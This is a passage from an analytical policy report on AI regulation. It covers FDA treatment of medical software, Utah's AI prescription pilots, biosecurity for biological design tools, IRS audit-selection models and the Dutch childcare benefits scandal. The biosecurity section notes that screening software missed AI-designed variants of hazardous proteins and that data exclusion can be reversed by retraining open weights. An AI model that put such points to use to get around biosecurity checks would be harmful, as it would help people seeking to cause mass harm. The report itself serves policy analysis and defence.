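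A company that sells software to tell patients whether to double their dose of blood-pressure pills is probably selling a medical device. If a general chatbot answers the same question, among thousands about recipes and tax returns, its maker has a good argument that the chatbot is not a medical device, even though the advice and the danger could be identical. Aguirre's licensing tiers depend on what a system can do, so under them the company could not escape regulation by saying the chatbot was not intended for medical use.

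If a company did apply for a licence to give general medical advice, the FDA would struggle to use most of its methods. No predicate has that use. A test for one eye disease has two possible answers, but a chatbot can name the right drug and the wrong dose, or be correct in every sentence and fail to tell someone to go to hospital. The agency would have to decide which patients and complaints to include in a trial. An update that improved advice about asthma might make advice about pregnancy worse, so a change control plan would need a test for almost every part of medicine.

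A company can avoid much of this by putting a broad model inside a narrow product. Aidoc's CARE model, for example, can learn many imaging tasks, and the company has obtained clearance for software that uses it to flag particular findings on scans. The FDA can test the software on each finding separately. This works because users cannot ask the model for anything else, as they could through a chat window.

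In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked the public to respond. The agency is still gathering opinions on the basic regulatory questions of how to assess these devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

Meanwhile, the United States has widened the range of medical software that needs no licence. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if it does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can review the reasons for its advice. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance saying it will not enforce the device rules against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

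A language model could therefore read a patient's notes, recommend one antibiotic to a doctor and display the guideline it relied on, all without authorisation. The exemption requires that the doctor be able to check the guideline, but it does not require evidence that doctors do so, and many probably will not because of automation bias. Software that gives the same advice directly to patients is not exempt.

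The FDA also relaxed its guidance on wellness products in January 2026. In July 2025 it had warned WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, that estimating blood pressure made its product a medical device. The new guidance lets makers of non-invasive wearables display such estimates without authorisation if they sell the devices for general wellness and make no claims about disease. A person with high blood pressure might interpret the reading the same way under either policy.

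### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has tried another way of allowing generative AI into medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a company that wants to test a product, if the company accepts conditions and submits reports. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists four medical pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks about the patient's health. It then sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to a pharmacy, or passes the patient to a doctor. The permitted list began with 192 drugs, and one has since been removed. The system cannot prescribe a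 new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

These limits are in a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. It lasts 12 months, and either side can end it at any time for any reason. The state promises not to punish the company for unlicensed practice, but this protection covers only the renewals the contract describes, so Utah has in effect written an intended use into the contract. The protection also covers the doctor whose name appears on the prescription, who may rely on the AI without ever dealing with the patient.

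Doctronic's prescription renewal pilot in Utah launched in January 2026. In the first phase, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Healthesystems reports that this phase covers the first 250 patients, that doctors review the next 1,000 patients' renewals after they are sent to a pharmacy, and that monthly reviews follow. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, which would leave the other 90% unreviewed. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

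Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported 97% of the AI's renewal recommendations. At these rates, the AI would approve 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of those approvals, and neither doctor would support about 22. The AI would decline the other 280 requests, and doctors would consider 87 of those refusals too cautious.

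The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor, because a second doctor reviewed a renewal only when the first had doubts. A second doctor might also have had doubts about some of the renewals that the first accepted. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent evaluation, and State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a sensible standard for a task on which doctors differ, but agreement doesn't show what happened to the patients.

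After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had found no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a determined user could exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that eleven board members asked the state to halt it, citing side effects and drug interactions. The office replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and it later formed a working group with the board. The objection was stronger for the later phases, which remove that approval.

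### Loosening oversight by stages

In October 2026, Utah went further by letting Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions to adults, Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Patients first complete a questionnaire and a scan of the face from five angles. The AI can prescribe only skin treatments, and clinicians handle anything else. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the company's three stages. The last column of the table below gives the highest rate of serious harm consistent, at 95% confidence, with observing no serious harm.

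| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors | Shortest duration | Rate that zero harms cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks | About 3% |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards | 8 weeks | About 0.6% |
| 3 | Later patients | Monthly sample of 10%, plus every escalation or side effect | Not stated | Depends on numbers |

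To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The adverse-event test is weak in the first stage, because doctors can stop a dangerous prescription before anyone takes it. The agreement rate is more informative, though 95% would allow five disagreements in 100 patients. Limits this loose may be acceptable for acne creams but would be reckless for blood thinners, so another company could not use the same stages unchanged for a riskier drug.

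The third stage could miss rare mistakes. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five contain an error that causes no immediate symptoms. A 10% sample has only about a 41% chance of including any of the five (1 − 0.9^5). Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Publishing details of those tests would help the state decide how large the sample should be.

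Utah's contracts have improved with experience. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the Doctronic pilot because the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids such terms where the AI's output causes physical, medical or legal harm. Patients may still have trouble winning a case. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled who is liable for this kind of AI, mostly because nobody has brought the question to court.

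Whether the FDA should be involved is also unsettled. States license doctors, while the federal government regulates devices. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Nolla's product looks even more like a device, because it analyses pictures of a patient's skin to choose a treatment. Utah's agreement leaves the company responsible for obtaining any federal permits.

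Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs, and Nolla is considering adding birth control and patients as young as 13. Mello warns that approving one limited use can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended. Utah could review each extension, as the FDA reviews each new intended use, but the state has about 40 further proposals to assess and has asked the medical board to help.

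One long-term idea in the state's slides is to license AI more as states license physicians. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would supervise a "digital residency", and the licensing agency would monitor the AI afterwards. A physician's licence covers nearly all of medicine, and patients rely on the physician to recognise when a case needs another clinician. To give an AI a licence that broad, regulators would need evidence that it also refers patients when it should, across conditions that nobody listed in advance, and a trial of one diagnosis in 900 people cannot provide that evidence.

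## Biological design tools, which are narrow but can be dangerous

The FDA reviews a new medicine before it goes on sale, but it does not license the software that helped a laboratory invent it. Much of that software is AI trained on proteins, genes or viruses. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe these biological tools as narrow but highly capable. The tools answer a limited kind of question and leave people to act on the answers, so they are tools by Karnofsky's definition, and many would probably qualify as narrow and passive under Aguirre's safe harbours. That makes them a good test of the idea that AI is safe as long as it doesn't act.

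### What the tools do

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines its shape and what it does. Some models take a sequence and predict the protein's shape, or how a mutation would change the protein. With others, a scientist specifies a shape or function and the model proposes a sequence that should have it. Many learn as language models do, by filling gaps in millions of natural sequences. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) describes esmGFP, a fluorescent protein that one such model designed. Its sequence is very different from those of natural proteins, but it glowed when researchers made it.

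Models trained on DNA can work with whole genomes. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers used such models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. The viruses worked in the laboratory. They are harmless to people, and doctors might one day use similar ones to treat infections.

These models have no goals, so the danger comes from what a person asks for and does with the answer. A program that predicts which mutations might let a virus escape people's immunity can help a company prepare a vaccine, and the same predictions could help an attacker. The lack of goals would not reduce this risk, even if Bengio and colleagues are right that an AI without goals would not try to escape human control. Karnofsky's safeguard, a person who reads the tool's report and decides whether to act on it, fails when that person is the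 attacker.

However, a digital design can't infect anyone until someone produces it physically. The Belfer Center at Harvard attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological data and biotechnology manufacturing, which together can turn a design into a physical product. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene at several points.

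### Why they need little computation

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey from early 2026, found that reported training runs used between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP. The smallest take roughly a day on one chip. The largest cost millions of dollars but use about a hundredth as much compute as those of leading language models. A protein model only has to learn the patterns in chains built from about 20 kinds of amino acid, whereas a language model learns from text about almost everything.

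Epoch AI could estimate computation for only a small subset of models, but most were also small, with between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. It thinks a lack of good data limits these models more than a lack of computation does.

Developers can also save work by adapting an existing model, as they did for 253 of the 1,196 models in the survey. They built 58 of those on ESM-2, a protein model whose weights anyone can download.

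### Ranking the tools and counting the safeguards

The research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index of biological tools in 2025. According to Zakaria, who works at RAND Europe, the researchers found 1,131 tools: 890 in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 by targeted searches. They judged that 367 of these might have frontier capabilities, and chose 57 that covered a range of tasks and designs. They scored each for its maturity, its availability and any capabilities that someone could misuse.

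RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they needed individual follow-up. The other 29 required no immediate action. At least eight of the 13 Red tools (more than 60%) were open source. The Red share, 23%, is a poor guide to biological tools in general, because the researchers deliberately selected advanced ones. It may also soon be out of date, since most of the 57 had appeared in the previous 18 months. RAND is therefore building an observatory that will look for new tools continuously.

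The published index does not name the 57 tools, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. This avoids giving attackers a list of the most useful ones, but outsiders cannot check the ratings, and a university cannot look up its own software. RAND plans to offer developers a calculator for assessing their own tools, though the result will not count as a safety certificate.

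RAND released another scoring method in February 2026. It covers five functions of viruses, including how they spread and which species they infect, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *Developing a risk-scoring tool for artificial intelligence-enabled biological design* (2026). Assessors score how severe a modification could be and how much skill a person would need to make it. The skill score matters because a tool that only a few experts can use becomes more dangerous if better AI makes it easy for others to use.

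To survey safeguards, Epoch AI's researchers collected about 34,000 papers, used language models to identify those that introduced a relevant AI model and to extract the details, and checked every reported safeguard by hand. Only 3.2% of the 1,196 models had one. The figure was 95% for leading general language models but 1.4% for the rest, which implies that only about 17 specialised biological models had any documented safeguard. Formal risk assessments before release were similarly rare, at 2.5% of all models.

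These figures probably make the field look somewhat more careless than it is. The count would leave out any safeguard that a paper doesn't mention, and many biological models are too harmless to need one. A better measure would be the share of the most dangerous tools that have safeguards, but Epoch AI releases its safeguard data only on request.

Neither the index nor the survey tested what an attacker could do with the tools. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that basic measurements are still missing, including how quickly the tools' abilities are changing and which interventions would matter. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND roadmap of nine ways to reduce the risk, told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI's biological abilities were advancing very fast but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

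### Leaving sensitive data out

Developers can try to keep dangerous capabilities out of a biological model by excluding some data from its training. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) argue that a biological model's capabilities, including those that worry biosecurity experts, are closely tied to its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, and of the open version of ESM3, a protein model, left out certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. Only about six specialised models have this safeguard, based on Epoch AI's percentages.

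Excluding data from training is a weak safeguard for a model whose weights are public, because someone who has the missing data can train the model further and restore the ability. Epoch AI's survey did not assess how well any safeguard works. Exclusion would be more effective if the data were hard to obtain, but developers share the training data for 46% of the models in the survey. Governments could restrict new data from the most sensitive experiments, though they cannot withdraw what scientists have already published. They would also have to avoid obstructing public health. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences that developers used for 38 of the models, also helps scientists follow outbreaks and update vaccines.

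### Managed access and the case for open models

Under managed access, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and decides who may use which functions. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has published a framework that covers levels of risk, tiers of access, and ways to check that a user is legitimate. For example, anyone might be able to use a program that predicts the shapes of ordinary proteins, but only researchers whose institutions vouched for them would be able to use one that predicts the properties of dangerous viruses. The developer could also keep records and withdraw access after suspicious use.

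There is little evidence of how well this works for biological tools, because few developers have tried it. Only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's survey were available solely through an interface that the developer controls. The arrangement also requires someone to check users, and universities, which produce most of the models, may lack the staff to do it. A doctoral student who publishes a model and then moves to another job is unlikely to spend years reviewing applications for access.

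Many scientists also object on principle, because they need the code and weights to check published results and often improve a model by adapting it, as they did with ESM-2. In 2024, Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in the journal *Nature* without releasing the code. Researchers protested, and six months later the company released the code and let academics apply for the weights. Open models also help laboratories that cannot afford to train their own, including some in countries where a new disease might first appear. If checks of legitimacy favour famous universities, these laboratories could lose access to tools they need for vaccines and diagnosis.

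The best reply is Zakaria's point that a developer can relax restrictions later but cannot take back a dangerous tool after publishing it. Guerra is also more concerned about open tools than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access for commercial reasons.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because hardly anyone proposes restricting access to all biological AI tools. If the Global Risk Index is roughly right, restricting the Red tools would leave most advanced biological AI open. But the restriction would have to come before release, and at least eight of the 13 Red tools are already open source. The developer of the next such tool would also need to know that it would be rated Red, which is difficult while the ratings remain confidential.

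### Screening orders for DNA

A scientist who wants to make a designed protein usually has a specialised company make the DNA that encodes it. The company can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work whatever software the customer used, even if its developer took no precautions.

AI has also made the comparison harder. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that screening software missed thousands of AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins, and that a repair reduced the misses to a small fraction of the more than 75,000 variants tested (WBHM, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*). One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said a significant challenge lay ahead, because existing software looks for known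 proteins of concern and cannot yet predict which newly invented ones would be dangerous.

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three ways for a government to promote screening: voluntary guidance, conditions on public funding, and binding regulation. Britain currently has guidance, the United States has funding conditions, and the European Commission has proposed regulation.

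**United States.** On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the lab), from approved suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. They must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

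The policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and verify the screening software, and the health department will publish a list of compliant suppliers. This is an improvement, but private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do no screening. Biosecurity experts quoted by 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, add that the policy does not cover synthesizers already in use and that NIST may not get enough money for this work.

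Congress could close the main gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in January by a Republican and a Democrat, would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The House has its own bill, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two and cover every supplier. Large American synthesis companies support a law that covers the whole market, because companies that run the checks now have to compete with others that save money by skipping them.

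National rules in the European Union differ or do not exist, according to the Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published by the Council of the EU. The act would require screening and reporting for biotechnology products of concern, according to a summary by the legislative tracker BILL. Parliament and the Council must both agree before the proposal can become law, under the procedure set out in the European Parliament's *European Biotech Act*.

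**United Kingdom.** The government published screening guidance in 2024. In a February 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), a minister confirmed that the guidance was voluntary and that officials were monitoring how many companies followed it. By August, ministers were considering a law that would require laboratories to check their customers and report worrying orders, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

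Screening appears to be cheap relative to the harm it might prevent. In *Competitive Compliance*, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) cite a British analysis that estimated about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and point out that free screening software has reduced the cost of compliance. The benefit estimate must be rough, because nobody can measure how often screening prevents attacks that are already very rare.

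### What a compute cap or a ban on agents would change

The 2023 US executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, compared with 10^26 for other models. The table applies this threshold, along with those from Aguirre and the draft treaty, to two hypothetical biological models.

| Rule | Threshold | Large model (5 × 10^23 FLOP) | Small model (10^20 FLOP) |
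|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's training cap | 10^27 FLOP | Legal | Legal |
| Aguirre's reporting rule | 10^25 | No report | No report |
| Rescinded US order | 10^23 | Report | No report |
| Draft treaty | 10^22 | Approval before training, unless exempt | Free |

At the price per operation that Epoch AI gives for the largest runs, the small model would cost less than $1,000 to train. A threshold low enough to include it would apply to university groups in dozens of countries, most of them doing harmless work. It would also measure danger poorly, because a small model trained on sensitive data can be more worrying than a large one trained on plant proteins. Halstead concludes in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that biological tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need their own policy. Aguirre's licensing tiers could provide one if they included his suggested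 exception for virology systems, but his cap on computation would not affect these tools.

A ban on agents would also leave the design tools legal, though it could make them harder for untrained people to use. An agent can choose the right programs and run them in sequence, work that now takes some expertise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines the combination of agents and design tools as a distinct risk, and Zakaria warns that it could lower the barriers to misuse. A ban would hinder a trained virologist or a state weapons programme much less than someone with little training, and people could still ask a chatbot for help.

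## Choosing whom to investigate in US tax audits and Dutch childcare benefits

Governments regulate other people's products when they license medical software or screen DNA orders, but tax and benefits offices also run their own models. One of the oldest uses is deciding whom to investigate. These offices receive far more returns and claims than their staff can check, so a model gives each return or claim a risk score, a number used to rank people or firms for inspection. Officials start with the highest scores.

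A model that scores people for investigation is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it only outputs a number and an official decides how to act on it. The harm it can do depends on what the number measures and what the office does to the people it selects.

### Measuring a gap in data that leave out race

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audits about one return in 200. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined whether it audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The team, which included IRS and Treasury staff, had anonymised data on about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. It also had the results of 71,878 audits of people whom the IRS picked at random between 2010 and 2014. Ordinary audits reveal errors only among people who already looked suspicious, so the random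 audits were the only good evidence about everyone else.

The IRS does not record race. The researchers estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood:

P(Black | names, place) ∝ P(Black) × P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(place | Black)

Suppose 12% of the population is Black, and a taxpayer has a first name three times as common among Black people as among others, a surname twice as common and an address in a neighbourhood four times as common. The odds that the taxpayer is Black start at 12 to 88, and multiplying them by 24 (3 × 2 × 4) gives a probability of about 77%. The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are independent within each group, which is probably false, but the estimates came close to the race people had stated on North Carolina voter records.

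The team then calculated the gap in two ways. One method counts the taxpayer in the example as 0.77 of a Black person and 0.23 of a non-Black person, and compares the two groups' average audit rates. This probably understates the gap, because it assigns some audits of Black people to the other group. The other fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probability of being Black, from zero to one. This probably overstates the gap, because names and neighbourhoods also reflect income and other things that affect audits. The North Carolina records supported both expectations, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

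The first method gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9. The second gave a ratio of 4.7. Results for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar. The software did not use race as an input, so a rule against doing so would have changed nothing.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a credit for low-paid workers that can exceed the tax they owe. Black taxpayers made 21% of these claims but faced 43% of the audits, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*. About two-thirds of audits of EITC claimants happen before the IRS pays the refund, so a family may wait months for money it needs for rent. The IRS conducts 94% of these audits by post and generally disallows a claim if nobody answers.

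### Errors, dollars and credits

A model that ranks taxpayers needs a target, which is what it predicts. Suppose taxpayer A has a 60% chance of owing $2,000 more than declared, and taxpayer B has a 20% chance of owing $50,000 more. A ranks first if the target is whether the taxpayer owes more, but B ranks first if the target is how much more, because the expected amounts are $1,200 for A and $10,000 for B.

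*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used the random audits to compare a model trained to find any error above $200 with models trained to predict the amount owed. Only 3.5% of the first model's audits found nothing, but it never selected anyone from the top fifth of earners and would have raised little more than $3 billion a year. More than 20% of the other models' audits found nothing, but they would have raised about $10 billion, mostly because they moved audits towards high earners.

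The cost of each audit can reverse the ranking again. Elzayn and colleagues put the average cost at about $23 for an ordinary EITC return and $370 for one with substantial business income. If A filed the first kind of return and B the second, auditing A brings in about $52 for every dollar the IRS spends, and auditing B about $27. When Black and colleagues held the budget at $125 million and chose the audits that brought in the most per dollar spent, nearly all fell on people with lower incomes. An agency short of money therefore has a reason to audit poorer people even if its model predicts dollar amounts.

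Whether a model predicts errors or dollars affects which income groups the IRS audits, but Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that this choice caused the racial gap. Much of the gap came from a policy decision to focus the IRS's main program for selecting EITC returns on credits that people should not have received, with little weight given to income they failed to declare. The researchers used the random audits to simulate other selection rules, keeping the number of audits the same. In the table, an "oracle" is a hypothetical rule that selects returns based on what each audit would find.

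| Rule for choosing EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average unpaid tax found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not comparable |
| Predicted credit errors | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Credit errors, oracle | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Total unpaid tax, oracle | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

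The rule that predicts credit errors is close to what the IRS did. Black claimants make mistakes about which children they may claim at a rate of about 27%, compared with 16% for others. One likely reason is that people can't claim the child of an unmarried partner who lives with them, and Black Americans are less likely to marry. But the largest sums come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black.

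Prediction errors widened the gap further. If the IRS had known every claimant's true credit errors and chosen audits on that basis alone, it would have audited Black claimants at less than twice the rate of others. It actually audited them at almost three times the rate. The IRS checks claims against birth records, which are more likely to lack the father's name for children whom Black taxpayers claim.

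Changing the target would raise the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, so the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33. The extra tax found, about $4,200 per audit, would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would need more skilled auditors. Audit rates would still be unequal, because the IRS would audit other claimants at almost four times the rate of Black claimants. The argument for the new rule is that it would direct audits at larger debts. Whether the IRS should prioritise wrongly claimed children or hidden business income is a policy question, and for years the agency answered it through the design of a scoring system whose details are confidential.

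### What the IRS changed

In a September 2023 letter to the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) accepted the general findings, which its own research and the Treasury's had confirmed. It promised far fewer audits by mail of the EITC and similar credits. It had also changed how the risk score used information about where children live, and it said it would test two other ways to choose cases and publish the results.

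In May 2025, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* that the IRS had introduced a new scoring model and greatly reduced EITC audits. The IRS was also planning a pilot to compare a machine-learning model with the existing rules, and had begun another that looked for questionable business expenses on returns claiming the credit, as the Stanford-led team had suggested. Neither pilot had produced results, and the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. It agreed to set one and to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

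Cutting the number of audits helps the people who are spared, but it doesn't correct how people are selected. If the IRS halved EITC audits across the board, the rates in the table would fall to 1.50% and 0.52%. The gap in percentage points would halve, but Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to face an audit. An annual check would therefore have to report the ratio as well as the difference.

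### AI at a smaller tax agency

The IRS had 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from the 10 reported in August 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Of the 126, 43 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those 43 were in operation. In most of them, the AI supplies a risk score or recommendation and an official decides whether to open an audit or investigation. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the agency had hundreds of uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

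This growth coincided with staff cuts at the IRS. The agency lost more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and more than 4,000 hires in 2026 left its headcount mostly unchanged, according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026). TIGTA (2025) noted in October 2025 that Treasury leaders expected AI to offset some of the losses. But the cuts also affected the people who build and check the models. GAO found that the main research unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, and that the team overseeing AI across the agency had lost more than three-quarters of its staff.

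Ranking tax returns is of little use without staff to audit them. One IRS official told GAO that the agency might never deploy a model for prioritising returns because it might have no staff to conduct the audits. Fewer audits also produce less data for training the next model. In the 2025 fiscal year, audits brought in $3.5 billion less than the year before (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*), a fall of 35% according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026).

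Those figures measure staff losses, so they are little help in judging whether the models choose well. A separate inspector general's report, described in Don't Mess With Taxes' *IRS watchdog says AI could make for more productive tax audits* (2025), found that many audits ended with no change to the tax bill and recommended feeding audit results back into the models. Many of the employees who left were revenue agents, who carry out audits. If those who remain can't handle enough complicated cases, the agency may gradually return to sending cheap letters to EITC claimants, regardless of which returns its models select.

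### The Dutch risk model

In the Netherlands, a risk score for childcare benefit applications helped to ruin families. The benefit covers part of what working parents spend on nurseries and childminders. The tax authority paid it in advance, based on parents' estimates, and checked them afterwards. From 2013 it scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, using what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model.

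The model learned from earlier applications that officials had found correct or incorrect. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and a "no" raised the score, according to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used this yes-or-no input. A news report in the AI Incident Database instead lists dual nationality as a major risk indicator, along with low income, but a parent with Dutch and Moroccan passports would count as Dutch under the yes-or-no input. The Data Protection Authority also found that the tax authority had unlawfully kept records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch people.

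A self-learning model can make this kind of bias grow. Imagine 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants, with errors in 10% of applications from each group. If officials check 50 Dutch applications and 200 foreign ones, they will find about 5 errors among the Dutch applications and 20 among the foreign ones. If the office then treats every unchecked application as correct, its records will show four times as many errors for foreign applicants, and the next version of the model will select even more of their applications for checking. A random sample like the one in the United States would reveal that the error rates were equal.

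Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show them why an application had scored highly. A caseworker who receives a high score without an explanation has to guess what is wrong with the application. Automation bias makes it easy to treat the score itself as evidence, especially when the parent has lost a receipt.

Besides using the model to select families, investigators pursued whole childminding agencies they suspected of fraud. In 2014 they stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used a single agency in Eindhoven, without first establishing what each family had done. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives the algorithm "a leading role" in the scandal. That fairly describes how the authority chose many of its targets, but it doesn't explain why being chosen was so disastrous.

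### Repayment in full

The debts were large because of how the authority interpreted the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves and prove that they had done so. If they couldn't prove the whole amount, the authority held that they were entitled to nothing.

Suppose childcare cost a family €12,000 in a year, of which the benefit covered €10,000, and the parents could document only €1,500 of their own €2,000 share. The undocumented €500 is one twenty-fourth of the total cost, so under a proportional rule the family would repay one twenty-fourth of the benefit, or about €417. The authority instead demanded the full benefit back, often for several years at once. It also refused ordinary payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence, so some lost their homes or jobs while still trying to find out what they had done wrong.

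Parents who appealed usually lost. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reduce the benefit in proportion. In 2017 one of the authority's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, had advised that it had treated the Eindhoven families unlawfully and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on the advice.

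According to Amnesty International, the Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families and disproportionately from ethnic minorities. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, which comes to more than €1.2 billion before any compensation for larger losses.

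### Inquiries and new institutions

A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, though he returned as prime minister after the election. A second, broader inquiry reached similarly harsh conclusions in 2024.

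The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which had listed about 270,000 people. Such fines go to the treasury, so one part of the state was in effect paying another, and the publicity probably hurt the tax authority more than the money did.

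In December 2022 the government then opened a public register in which agencies describe the algorithms they use. In January 2023 a new department of the Data Protection Authority began coordinating the many bodies that supervise algorithms. Neither the register nor the department requires an agency to get a licence before using a risk model, whereas a company must get one before selling software that reads X-rays in the United States.

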